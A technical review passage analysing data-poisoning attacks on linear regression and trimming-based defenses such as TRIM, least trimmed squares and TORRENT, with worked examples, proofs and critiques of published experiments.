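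Huber regression was almost immune to Flip. It also had the lowest error without poison, so its robustness did not come at the expense of accuracy on this dataset. Flip is close to the easiest attack for Huber regression to resist, because the poisoning points have very large residuals, whose influence the Huber loss caps, and real features, which seldom give them unusual leverage. The result does not carry over to attackers who also choose the features. Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression did worse than undefended ridge regression against OptP on the house data.

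### Nopt, and which data the error refers to

Wen and colleagues report that their attack, Nopt, does more damage than the 2018 optimization attack, which they call Opt. They compared the two on the three earlier datasets and a bicycle-rental dataset, with four types of linear regression and 20 percent poison. Nopt produced a higher MSE than Opt in all 16 cases. The difference ranged from 8 percent, for ridge regression on the warfarin data, to a factor of about 4 on the bicycle data.

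These numbers may not measure damage to predictions. Wen and colleagues split their data into training, validation and test sets, but they never state that the attack figures come from the test set. They define the MSE over the training points and write that Nopt affects "the MSE of the final model on the training data set". This most likely means that the error includes the poisoning points. Nopt maximizes almost exactly that quantity, so it should score highest on this measure whether or not it harms predictions on clean data.

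Training error can be a misleading measure of damage, as the earlier example with clean points on the line $y = 0.5x$ shows. Ten poisoning points at $(1,1)$ do harm there, while five at $(1,1)$ and five at $(1,0)$ do none. But the MSE on all 110 training points is 0.0175 for the harmful attack and 0.0227 for the harmless one, so ranking the attacks by training error would wrongly rate the harmless one as more damaging.

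The published tables raise further doubts. One gives Opt errors on the house data of 0.055, 0.07 and 0.085 for ordinary least squares, ridge regression and LASSO, all with 20 percent poison. Another gives the same three numbers for LASSO alone with 4, 12 and 20 percent poison. The numbers for the other datasets repeat in the same way, so at least one of the tables must be mislabeled. The baseline also differs from the original experiments. For LASSO on the house data with 20 percent poison, Wen and colleagues report an MSE of 0.085 for Opt, while the best variant of Jagielski and colleagues reached 0.369. The two papers may have measured different things, but then the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is stronger. Nopt might be a better attack, and a test on clean data would show whether it is.

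### Do linear models need a bilevel attack?

StatP's wins raise the possibility that the computationally intensive search is unnecessary. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) examined this for linear classifiers in *The Hammer and the Nut*, where the hammer is bilevel optimization and the nut is a linear model.

The heuristic attack picks a class to imitate and places each poisoning point where examples of that class are densest, but labels it as another class. To save computation, it builds every point as a weighted combination of a few real examples and adjusts only the weights. The attacker never retrains the classifier and doesn't need the training set. The resulting points can be far from the bilevel problem's optimum. In a two-dimensional illustration, the optimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, while the heuristic puts its points in the middle of a class.

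Cinà and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of small color photographs, against support vector machines and logistic regression. It lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and more when the classifier was weakly regularized. It was also much faster. With 20 percent poison on the digits, the heuristic took about 11 seconds, compared with two to eight minutes for the bilevel attacks. Against logistic regression on the photographs, it took under 10 seconds, compared with roughly two to five hours.

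This attack closely resembles Flip, since both attach a false answer to a typical set of features. But there are two reasons not to apply the result directly to regression. First, the bilevel attacks maximize the classifier's loss, whereas the experiments measured its accuracy. Making a few predictions extremely wrong can greatly increase the loss while barely changing the accuracy, so the bilevel attacks were partly optimizing the wrong quantity. In regression, the attacker's objective and the measure of success are usually both the MSE. Second, the attacker has little choice of labels in classification, whereas choosing the responses is a large part of the attack in regression.

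### How much damage would random outliers do?

Cinà and colleagues also ran an attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen examples. This is closer to a random control than anything in the main regression experiments, but the flipped labels are still deliberately wrong. A true control for regression would add the same number of points, with features drawn from the clean data and responses drawn independently of those features. The papers by Jagielski et al., Müller et al. and Wen et al. don't report one. The factor of 6.83 is relative to BGD, which is also an optimized attack, so it doesn't measure how much worse optimized points are than noise. Two papers discussed earlier did compare an attack with random changes, but each used the best of thousands of random tries, and one of them targeted a single weight.

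A rough calculation can stand in for the missing control. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training points has random responses with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and features like those of the clean data. At any given $x$, the average response is then $(1-\varepsilon)f(x) + \varepsilon m$, where $f$ is the clean model. Least squares approximately learns this average, so the excess MSE is about

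$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(m-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d+1}{N}.$$

The first term is a systematic pull toward the mean of the false responses. The second comes from chance variation in a particular random draw and grows with the number of features $d$. For responses spread evenly over $[0,1]$, $m = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/12$. If the clean predictions stay between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 0.20$. The second is about 0.008 for the house data. The second term would be larger if some features nearly duplicated others, and smaller with a penalty on the weights.

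Random outliers would therefore add about 0.01 to 0.02 to the MSE on the house data. On this estimate, the best optimized attack, with an MSE of 0.369, does around twenty times as much damage or more, and even BGD does a few times as much. The advantage over random points must be much smaller on the loan data, where the best attack reached a total MSE of only 0.038. Random noise with 20 percent of the points is still harmful, because an added error of 0.02 would be several times the clean error on the house data, if that error is about 0.0024.

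### Where the advantage over noise comes from

An attack can beat random outliers by using more extreme responses, more extreme features, or points coordinated to push the fit in the same direction. A small example separates these effects. The clean data are 100 points spread evenly over $[0,1]$ on the line $y = 0.2 + 0.6x$, the model is a line with an intercept, and the attacker adds ten points ($\alpha = 0.10$).

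| Ten added points | Excess MSE |
|---|---|
| random features, random responses | about 0.0004 |
| random features, response at the bound further from the line | about 0.0035 |
| five at (0, 1) and five at (1, 0) | 0.0114 |
| all ten at (1, 0) | 0.0131 |

Choosing the further bound for each response multiplies the damage by about eight, and moving the features to the ends multiplies it by another three. The third row is what StatP would typically produce here, and Flip would come very close. Concentrating all ten points at one corner adds only 15 percent to the damage. With one feature, simple rules therefore achieve most of the damage an attacker can do, and the attacker needs to know little about the model beyond whether its predictions are high or low.

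The LASSO results on real house data only partly agree with the example. Switching from inverse to boundary flipping, which only makes the starting responses more extreme, tripled the MSE from 0.054 to 0.172. But the largest gain came from computing the attack's objective on validation data, which raised the MSE sevenfold, from 0.052 to 0.369, with joint movement and inverse flipping. Such an attack can find weakly determined directions, which neither StatP nor Flip searches for and which a model with one feature and 100 clean points does not have. On the loan data, which have far fewer features, the same change of objective raised the MSE by only 17.5 percent.

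Jagielski and colleagues give no results for the flipped starting points before optimization, so their experiments don't show how much the gradient steps contribute. Flip is almost the same as boundary flipping without gradient steps, so comparing it with OptP on the same linear models would come close to measuring that contribution. On the house data, this would take only a few minutes of computation.

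## TRIM: fitting only the points with the smallest residuals

TRIM, the defense of Jagielski and colleagues, repeatedly discards the points with the largest residuals and refits the model until the result stops improving. It targets large residuals because a poisoning point needs one to move the model much. Discarding only once may remove clean points and keep poisoned ones, because the residuals are measured against a model already pulled toward the poisoned points. Statisticians had been using the same idea against ordinary outliers for decades.

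### Least trimmed squares

In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw proposed fitting a regression model by minimizing the sum of only the $h$ smallest squared residuals, where $h$ is at least half the number of points. This is least trimmed squares. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, calls it one of the most popular robust regression methods across several disciplines. For $N$ points with residuals sorted by size, $|r_{(1)}| \le \dots \le |r_{(N)}|$, the problem is

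$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{h} r_{(i)}(\theta)^2 .$$

The $h$ smallest squared residuals are also the subset of size $h$ with the smallest sum. Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017), in *The Trimmed Lasso*, therefore write the problem as a joint choice of coefficients and subset:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{|I| = h} \; \sum_{i\in I} r_i(\theta)^2 .$$

They describe this as an optimistic form of robustness, because the modeler chooses which observations to ignore.

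The main attraction of the method is its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. *Outlier detection in regression* (Gómez and Neto, 2023) explains that the breakdown point is zero for least squares, ridge regression and Huber regression, since one sufficiently extreme point is enough. Least trimmed squares reaches 50 percent, the best possible value, when it keeps about half of the points. This property is less useful against an attacker who has to stay within $[0,1]$ and so cannot push the estimate arbitrarily far anyway. It also applies to the exact solution, which is hard to compute.

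Most users therefore rely on an approximate algorithm, FAST-LTS, whose best-known version Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published in 2006. It alternates between two easy steps, discarding the points with the largest residuals under the current model and refitting the model to the rest. TRIM uses the same two steps.

### The trimmed problem and why it is hard

TRIM keeps $n$ of the $N = n+p$ training points, as many as there are clean ones. With $\mathcal{D}^I$ for the points in the subset $I$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the learner's usual loss, including any penalty on the weights, the problem is

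$$\min_{\theta,\, I} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^I, \theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I \subset \{1,\dots,N\}, \; |I| = n .$$

The defender has to know $p$ to set the size of the subset, and Jagielski and colleagues require $\alpha < 1$, so that most of the data are clean. They don't expect the subset to exclude every poisoning point, but they argue that any that remain must lie close to the fitted model and so cannot distort it much. They support this with an error bound.

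The defender could fit an ordinary regression if the right subset were known, or sort the residuals to find the subset if the right coefficients were known. Finding both together is difficult because there are so many subsets. With 467 clean points and 117 poisoning points ($\varepsilon = 0.20$), there are more than $10^{125}$ ways to choose which points to keep. Least trimmed squares is NP-hard, and Gómez and Neto note that it is hard even to approximate.

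However, most of those subsets are not the $n$ points with the smallest residuals under any model. As the coefficients change, the set of the $n$ smallest residuals changes only when two points have residuals of equal size. Each such tie defines a hyperplane in the space of coefficients, and all models in a region between hyperplanes select the same subset. For a fixed number of features, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of points. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) applies the same kind of geometry to a variant that adds a fixed penalty for each discarded point instead of fixing how many to discard. On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, its solver came within 1 percent of a proven optimum in one minute, while no competing method did so in an hour.

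The exponent of the polynomial grows with the number of features, so this does not make the 275-feature house-price problem tractable. Real data can also be much harder than synthetic data. Gómez and Neto's best exact method solved every synthetic case within 11 seconds, including cases with 500 points and 20 features, but it reached its ten-minute limit on some real datasets with only about 60 points and 10 features.

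### The algorithm

TRIM does not attempt an exact solution. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose $n$ of the $N$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every point under the current model, including the points left out of the last fit.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest absolute residuals.
4. Refit the model to these points and record the loss on them.
5. Stop if the loss is the same as in the previous round. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

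A point that TRIM discards in one round can return in a later one, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

The algorithm always terminates. Let $I_k$ and $\theta_k$ be the subset and the model after round $k$, and let $R_k = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I_k}, \theta_k)$ be the loss. Then

$$R_k = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I_k}, \theta_k) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I_k}, \theta_{k-1}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I_{k-1}}, \theta_{k-1}) = R_{k-1}.$$

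The first inequality holds because $\theta_k$ is the best model for $I_k$. The second holds because $I_k$ contains the $n$ points that $\theta_{k-1}$ fits best, while the penalty on the weights stays the same. So the loss never rises. Each subset has exactly one minimum loss, so as long as the loss keeps falling, the algorithm cannot return to an earlier subset. There are finitely many subsets, so the loss must eventually stop falling, and TRIM then stops. (The proof that Jagielski and colleagues print has the wrong indices on some of the models, but the argument is the same.)

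When TRIM stops, neither refitting the model nor reselecting the points can lower the loss on its own. Unless two points tie for the last place in the subset, the final model is a local minimum of the trimmed loss, though a different model may have a much lower loss.

### Two rounds on seven points

Suppose five clean points lie on the line $y = 0.5x$, at $x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$, and an attacker adds two points, $(1,1)$ and $(0.8,1)$. The poisoning ratio, $\alpha = 0.40$, is high, but it keeps the example small. Fitting a line through the origin to all seven points by least squares gives a slope of 0.755.

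Suppose TRIM's random start consists of both poisoning points and the clean points at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The fit to these five points has a slope of 0.769. The table shows the absolute residuals under this model and the next one.

| Point | Starting model (slope 0.769) | After one refit (slope 0.727) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.162 | 0.136 |
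| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.215 | 0.182 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.269, discarded | 0.227 |
| (1, 1), poison | 0.231 | 0.273, discarded |
| (0.8, 1), poison | 0.385, discarded | 0.418, discarded |

In the first round, TRIM discards one poisoning point and, wrongly, the clean point at $x = 1$. The refit still lowers the slope to 0.727, which gives that clean point a smaller residual than the remaining poisoning point. The second round keeps exactly the five clean points and recovers the slope of 0.5. The average squared residual on the kept points falls from 0.069 at the start to 0.027 and then to 0. A third round leaves it at 0, so TRIM stops.

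### A start that leads to the wrong line

Suppose TRIM's random start on the same seven points contains both poisoning points and the clean points at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The fit now has a slope of 0.945. The largest residual among these five points is 0.267, while the two clean points left out have residuals of 0.356 and 0.445. TRIM therefore keeps the same five points and stops because the loss has not changed.

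On clean test data spread evenly over $[0,1]$, this model has an MSE of 0.066, three times the undefended fit's 0.022. The defense discarded the two clean points that pulled the line down most strongly. Two of the 21 possible starting subsets lead to this solution, and the other 19 recover the clean line.

The problem remains with less poison if the poisoning points have much more leverage than the clean ones. For example, with ten clean points on the same line at $x = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 0.50$ and two poisoning points at $(1,1)$ ($\alpha = 0.20$), at least 39 of the 66 possible starts end with a slope of 0.898. This happens because the poisoning points pull the line so close to themselves that their residuals become smaller than those of the clean points at 0.45 and 0.50.

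One remedy that takes little computation is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss. FAST-LTS does this, but the published version of TRIM uses a single start. In the last example, the chance that ten independent starts all fail is below 1 percent. But repetition helps only if the clean points have the lowest trimmed loss, and an attacker who expects TRIM can try to prevent that.

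Gómez and Neto measured how often a fast alternating algorithm of this kind fails on larger problems. They generated random features, shifted the responses of randomly chosen points by 1,000 and compared the algorithm with their exact method. In eight of nine settings, the alternating algorithm found the optimal solution every time. It failed in the setting with 100 points, 20 features and 40 percent outliers, where it identified only 65 percent of the outliers on average, while the exact method identified all of them. The squared error of its weights was about 110 times the squared length of the true weights, compared with 0.004 times for the exact method and 27 times for ridge regression without trimming.

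A stronger ridge penalty prevented the failure in that setting but added some bias. On real datasets, Gómez and Neto report that the fast algorithm was often optimal but gave extremely poor solutions in the other cases. The synthetic failures occurred at twice the highest poisoning rate used in most attack experiments, which is reassuring for TRIM. But these outliers were random, and an attacker would also choose their features.

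### Tests against Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against OptP, their strongest gradient attack, with ridge regression and LASSO on the warfarin, loan and house-price data. They compared TRIM with Huber regression and RANSAC, and with two defenses against deliberate corruption.

One of these, RONI (short for "reject on negative impact"), comes from spam filtering. It trains the model with and without a point and rejects the point if including it noticeably worsens predictions on a validation set. The validation set had 50 points and could itself contain poison. The other defense, a robust regression method by Chen and colleagues, assumes uncorrelated features. That assumption fails on these data, and the method raised the error to as much as 63,087 times that of an undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs.

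The most detailed comparison is for ridge regression on the house-price data. The table rescales the published ratios so that the model trained without poison has an MSE of 1.

| Defense | Test MSE relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71.1 |
| RANSAC | 4.66 |
| TRIM | at most 1.01 |

Huber regression made the undefended error 3.28 times worse, and RONI made it 18 percent worse. RANSAC removed most of the damage but left an error 4.66 times that of the clean model. TRIM's error was at most 1 percent above the clean model's for both types of regression on every dataset. Huber regression's error was up to 1,295 times TRIM's, and RANSAC's was up to 75 times TRIM's. These ratios must come from other combinations of model and dataset, since neither appears in the table.

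With LASSO on the house data, TRIM's error was 6.4 percent lower than the clean model's. TRIM keeps exactly $n$ points, so if it had discarded every poisoning point, it would have reproduced the clean model. Unless the LASSO penalty changed, TRIM must have kept at least one poisoning point in place of a clean one, and this happened to lower the error.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure of the older methods to poisoning points that resemble the clean data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TRIM finds poison only by its large residuals and would also have failed if the poison had been close to the clean model. Other differences between the methods probably matter more. Huber regression does not limit leverage, and it never discards a point entirely. Its penalty on the weights may also have been too weak. Jagielski and colleagues report tuning only the threshold of the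 Huber loss, and scikit-learn's version applies very little ridge penalty by default. With 275 features and 467 clean points, a weak penalty leaves many directions for an attacker to exploit.

RANSAC depends on drawing a random sample that contains no poison, which becomes unlikely as the number of features grows. An unpenalized model with 275 features and an intercept needs at least 276 points. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, a random sample of that size is clean less than once in $10^{26}$ draws. A ridge model can be fitted to fewer points, but even a sample of 25 is clean less than once in 250 draws. TRIM's starting subset almost certainly contains poison too, but later rounds can remove it.

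TRIM was also the fastest defense. The table gives average running times in seconds.

| Defense | House prices | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RANSAC | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Huber regression | 7.86 | 0.37 |
| RONI | 15.69 | 14.80 |

Two conditions made the test easier for TRIM than a real attack might be. First, TRIM received the exact number of poisoning points as an input. RANSAC also used this number, to decide whether to accept a model, but Huber regression did not need it. Second, OptP maximizes the error of an undefended model, and its objective does not reward small residuals. Most versions of OptP also start by moving responses to the ends of the permitted range, where a defense based on residuals can find them most easily. The results therefore show that TRIM removes poison designed for an undefended learner, but not how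 well it would work against an attacker who plans for trimming.

### Does TRIM take exponential time?

Wen and colleagues argue that TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case because it might have to go through every subset of size $n$ before it stops. For 300 clean points and 20 percent poison, they give a worst-case time of at least $5^{80}$ seconds. They cite this worst case as a reason to prefer their own defense, Proda.

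This is an upper bound on the number of rounds, and it also follows from the termination proof. Showing that TRIM is slow would require a dataset on which it takes that many rounds, and Wen and colleagues don't provide one. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM never took more than a few dozen rounds.

The bound is also far too loose when there are few features, as in the defense experiments of Wen and colleagues, which used three to eight. With three features, an intercept and 375 points, the geometric argument shows that TRIM could ever select at most about $10^{19}$ of the roughly $10^{80}$ possible subsets. This limit is still too large to be useful in practice, but for a fixed number of features it grows polynomially with the size of the dataset.

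A small change to the stopping rule gives a much better limit on the number of rounds. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, stop a similar algorithm once a round improves the objective by less than a tolerance $\eta$, so it takes at most on the order of $1/\eta$ rounds. TRIM's loss starts at no more than 0.25, the largest loss that a constant prediction of 0.5 can give, and cannot fall below zero. With a tolerance of 0.00001, TRIM would therefore stop within about 25,000 rounds, however large the dataset.

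The running times that Wen and colleagues report also favor TRIM. Proda fits a model to each of many small random groups of $\gamma$ points, extends each group to the $n$ points closest to its model, and keeps the set with the lowest MSE. It draws enough groups that at least one almost certainly contains no poison. At 20 percent poison and $\gamma = 50$, Proda takes 807 seconds, while TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average. Wen and colleagues calculated these times from iteration counts rather than measuring them. They state a speed of 1,000 iterations per microsecond, but their figures for Proda match 1,000 per second. At that speed, TRIM's average corresponds to 21 rounds, in line with the 2018 experiments.

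Proda's running time grows exponentially with its group size $\gamma$. It needs about $11.5/(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma$ groups, and Wen and colleagues recommend that $\gamma$ exceed the number of features. With all 275 features of the house data and $\varepsilon = 0.20$, it would need more than $10^{27}$ groups.

### Trimming in other models

The same alternation works for any model that assigns a loss to each training example. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, applied it to neural networks, which tend to fit clean examples earlier in training than bad ones. In one test, they systematically mislabeled 40 percent of the images in a set of small color photographs. Trimming raised an image classifier's accuracy from 62 to 81 percent, compared with 90 percent for a classifier trained only on the correctly labeled images. They also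 proved that, for linear regression with corrupted responses, each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, up to an error that is proportional to the noise and remains even with unlimited data. The proof requires a large enough share of clean data, well-behaved features and a subset smaller than the number of clean points.

Awasthi and colleagues later improved this result. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an adversary who has seen the sample replaces a small share $\varepsilon$ of the responses, the final error is at most of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Shen and Sanghavi's bound stays at order $\sigma$ however small $\varepsilon$ is. Before that improvement, other researchers had lowered the bound for this kind of trimming to order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and proved a bound of order $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for Huber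 regression, which is slightly better than Awasthi and colleagues' bound for trimming. No method can do better than order $\sigma\varepsilon$. These guarantees cover an adversary who changes only responses, but a poisoner in the regression attacks also chooses the features. To handle corrupted features, Awasthi and colleagues first filter out points with unusual features, which requires the defender to know the covariance of the clean features.

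## What the guarantee for trimming proves

Jagielski and colleagues prove a theorem about TRIM that assumes nothing about the clean data or how the attacker chooses the poisoning points, so it covers adaptive attackers, even ones who know the defense. The theorem is correct, but it does not imply their summary of it, which is that poisoning at a ratio of up to $\alpha = 0.20$ can raise the MSE by at most a quarter.

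### The theorem and its proof

Let $\hat\theta$ be the learner's fit to the $n$ clean points alone, and let $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde I$ be the model and the subset that together solve the trimmed problem exactly. If $\alpha < 1$, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points for which

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D', \tilde\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta).$$

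The proof takes four steps:

1. The clean data are one of the candidate subsets of size $n$, so the best subset and model do at least as well: $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{\tilde I}, \tilde\theta) \le \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta)$.
2. The attacker added only $\alpha n$ points, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the $n$ kept points are clean. Let $D'$ consist of $(1-\alpha)n$ of them.
3. Squared residuals and the penalty are never negative, so the squared residuals on $D'$ add up to at most $n\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{\tilde I}, \tilde\theta)$.
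4. Dividing by the $(1-\alpha)n$ points in $D'$ and applying step 1 gives the bound.

At $\alpha = 0.20$ the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ is 1.25. Jagielski and colleagues test poisoning *rates* up to $\varepsilon = 0.20$, which means $\alpha = 0.25$ and a factor of 1.33. With ridge regression or LASSO, the right-hand side also contains the penalty on the clean model's weights, which loosens the bound. Jagielski and colleagues know of no attack that exploits this.

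### TRIM may miss the global optimum

Step 1 requires the exact solution of the trimmed problem, and Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may not find it. In the earlier seven-point example, the clean loss is zero, so the theorem implies that the global optimum fits at least three of the five clean points perfectly. From the bad start, TRIM fits none of the five clean points perfectly.

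Steps 2 to 4 hold for any model and subset, however TRIM found them. If TRIM stops with a trimmed loss of $R$, the model's MSE is at most $R/(1-\alpha)$ on some set of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points. A defender who knows $\alpha$ can compute this bound. In the seven-point example, $R$ is 0.035, so the bound is 0.058, and the actual MSE on the three clean points that TRIM kept is 0.037.

### A counterexample with 120 points

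The theorem also leaves out $\alpha n$ of the clean points, and the model's error on those can be large. The following example, which is not from the paper, fits a line through the origin:

| Points | Number | Feature | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | 10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Poisoning | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The poisoning ratio is $\alpha = 0.20$, and the defender keeps 100 of the 120 points. Every line through the origin fits the 80 points at zero perfectly. The line with slope 1 also fits the 20 poisoning points perfectly, so these 100 points give a trimmed loss of zero. Keeping the clean data gives a small positive loss, because the clean responses at $x = 1$ differ slightly. The global optimum therefore keeps all the poison and discards every clean point that carries information about the slope.

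| Model | Slope | MSE on all clean points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fit | 0.010 | 0.00002 |
| Least squares on all 120 points | 0.505 | 0.049 |
| Trimmed optimum | 1.000 | 0.196 |

The theorem holds because the 80 points at zero form the set $D'$, and the error on them is zero. But the defended model's MSE over all clean points is 9,800 times the clean fit's and four times the undefended model's. Halving the difference between the two clean responses roughly quadruples the ratio to the clean fit, so no fixed factor can bound it.

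Restarts make TRIM's result worse here. About 40 percent of random starts contain more poisoning points than clean points at $x = 1$, and TRIM then ends at a slope of 1. A defender who runs TRIM ten times and keeps the result with the lowest loss will choose that slope more than 99 percent of the time.

If the defender clips predictions to $[0,1]$, the error over all the clean data can be bounded. The squared errors on $D'$ sum to at most $n\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta)$, and each of the other $\alpha n$ clean points contributes at most 1, so the clean MSE is at most $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta) + \alpha$. The counterexample comes close to this bound. Without further assumptions, the guarantee at $\alpha = 0.20$ is therefore an MSE of at most slightly more than 0.20, while always predicting 0.5 guarantees an MSE of at most 0.25.

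### From the subset to all the clean data

Jagielski and colleagues extend the guarantee from $D'$ to the whole clean dataset by arguing that the clean points share one distribution, so the MSE on $D'$ must be close to the MSE on all of them, for any model and any subset. That would be reasonable if $D'$ were drawn at random, but it contains clean points that trimming kept because the model fits them well.

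A version of the argument works if the errors cannot concentrate in a few clean points. Suppose that, for every model, any $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points account for at least a fraction $c$ of the total squared error on the clean data. The total on $D'$ is at most $n\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta)$, so

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \tilde\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}, \hat\theta).$$

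In the counterexample, $c$ is zero because a slope of 1 has no error on 80 of the clean points. If the features and the noise are Gaussian and there are many more points than features, every model has Gaussian residuals. The smallest 80 percent of the squared residuals then make up about 35 percent of the total, which gives a factor of 2.9, so this argument does not give 1.25 even for ideal data. TRIM's measured errors are much lower than this factor would allow, at most 1 percent above the clean model's, but they describe only the attacks in the experiments, not the worst case.

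### Small groups that determine a direction

The counterexample works because only 20 clean points determine the slope and the attacker can add just as many. Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) give an exact threshold for a related problem in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, a forerunner of TRIM by three of the same researchers. The problem is to find the low-dimensional subspace that contains the clean feature vectors after an attacker has added $p$ others. Let $m$ be the largest number of clean points that lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer. If $p + m \ge n$, no algorithm can succeed against every attacker with probability above one half. If $p + m < n$ and there is no noise, a search over all subsets of size $n$ always succeeds.

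The same count decides whether exact trimming works for regression without noise. A wrong model with zero trimmed loss would have to fit at least $n - p$ clean points perfectly. It would agree with the true model on those points, so they would all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. No such subspace contains more than $m$ clean points, so this is impossible if $m < n - p$. In the counterexample, $m$ is 80, so $p + m$ is exactly 100 and the condition fails. If the attacker also copied the slight noise, no other method could do better there, because the defender would see two groups of 20 points at $x = 1$ and could not tell which was clean.

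Real data can contain such groups. If ten houses in a training set belong to one neighborhood, only those houses determine the weight of the neighborhood's 0/1 column. Ten poisoning points with the same code and consistent false prices can influence that weight more than the real houses do. The damage is confined to houses in that neighborhood, but an attacker with 117 points can do this to several neighborhoods.

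With noise, a useful assumption has to require that every large subset of the points determines the coefficients well in every direction, because a condition on the number of points is not enough. Suppose one of the 80 clean points at zero moves to $x = 0.001$ and keeps its response of 0. Then $m$ is 79, which satisfies the count condition, but a slope of 1 misses that point by only 0.001 and still has a lower trimmed loss than the clean fit.

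### Hard thresholding

Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, proved a guarantee under such an assumption. Their algorithm, TORRENT, uses the same alternation as TRIM but starts from all the data. The adversary sees the features, the true weights and the noise, and can then change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the responses by any amount, but cannot change the features.

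Suppose the defender discards a share $\beta \ge \varepsilon$ of the $N$ points in each round. For a subset $S$, the eigenvalues of $\sum_{i\in S} x_ix_i^\top$ measure how much its features vary in each direction. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue that any subset of $(1-\beta)N$ points can have, and $\Lambda$ the largest that any subset of $\beta N$ points can have. The condition is

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\frac{\Lambda}{\lambda} < 1 .$$

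This condition requires any set of points small enough to discard to carry much less information about each direction than the points that remain. The counterexample violates it because the 20 discarded points can have a sum of squared features of 20, and so can the 100 kept points, which makes the left-hand side 2.41.

Without noise, the proof tracks the corruptions $b_S$ of the responses that are still in the kept set $S$. These are the only source of error in the refitted weights, and a large $\lambda$ limits how far they can move the fit. A corrupted point can stay only by displacing a clean point with at least as large a residual, and a small $\Lambda$ limits those clean residuals. Combining the two steps gives

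$$\lVert b_{S_{t+1}}\rVert_2 \;\le\; (1+\sqrt2)\,\frac{\Lambda}{\lambda}\,\lVert b_{S_t}\rVert_2 ,$$

so the remaining corruption shrinks by a constant factor in every round, and the weights converge to the true ones. This deals with both gaps in the TRIM theorem. It applies to what the algorithm actually returns, not to a global optimum it may never find, and it bounds the error of the weights and hence of every prediction.

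The guarantee tolerates only a small share of corrupted responses. For Gaussian features and enough data, Bhatia and colleagues state that the condition holds for $\beta$ below 1/65, or 1.5 percent. The proof they write out reaches only 1/190, and they attribute the 1/65 figure to a more careful version. With unlimited Gaussian data, a direct calculation shows that the condition holds up to about 5 percent, far below the 20 percent in the poisoning experiments. No algorithm can tolerate half, because the adversary could then make half of the responses follow a different linear model exactly.

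In simulations, TORRENT worked with about 40 percent of responses corrupted, but those corruptions were random. It also did better as the corruptions got larger, since larger errors are easier to detect.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound on the weight error is of order $\sigma$ and does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ falls. Ordinary least squares on a large clean dataset has an error close to zero, so the bound is weak when the amount of poison is very small.

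### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi and colleagues closed most of that gap with a bound of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is below some small, unspecified constant and that the features are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Their algorithm first discards the share $\varepsilon$ of points with the largest absolute responses. In every later round, it leaves out a further share $\varepsilon$, the points that fit the current model worst.

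The proof applies to any point where the algorithm stops, not just a global optimum. At such a point, the gradient of the trimmed loss is nearly zero in the direction of the true weights, so the pulls of the clean and corrupted points on the model almost balance. The clean points pull the model toward the true weights more strongly the further away it is. The pull of the corrupted points is limited because each one that is kept has a residual no larger than those of the discarded clean points. Under these assumptions, the two pulls can balance only near the true weights, so every stopping point is close to them.

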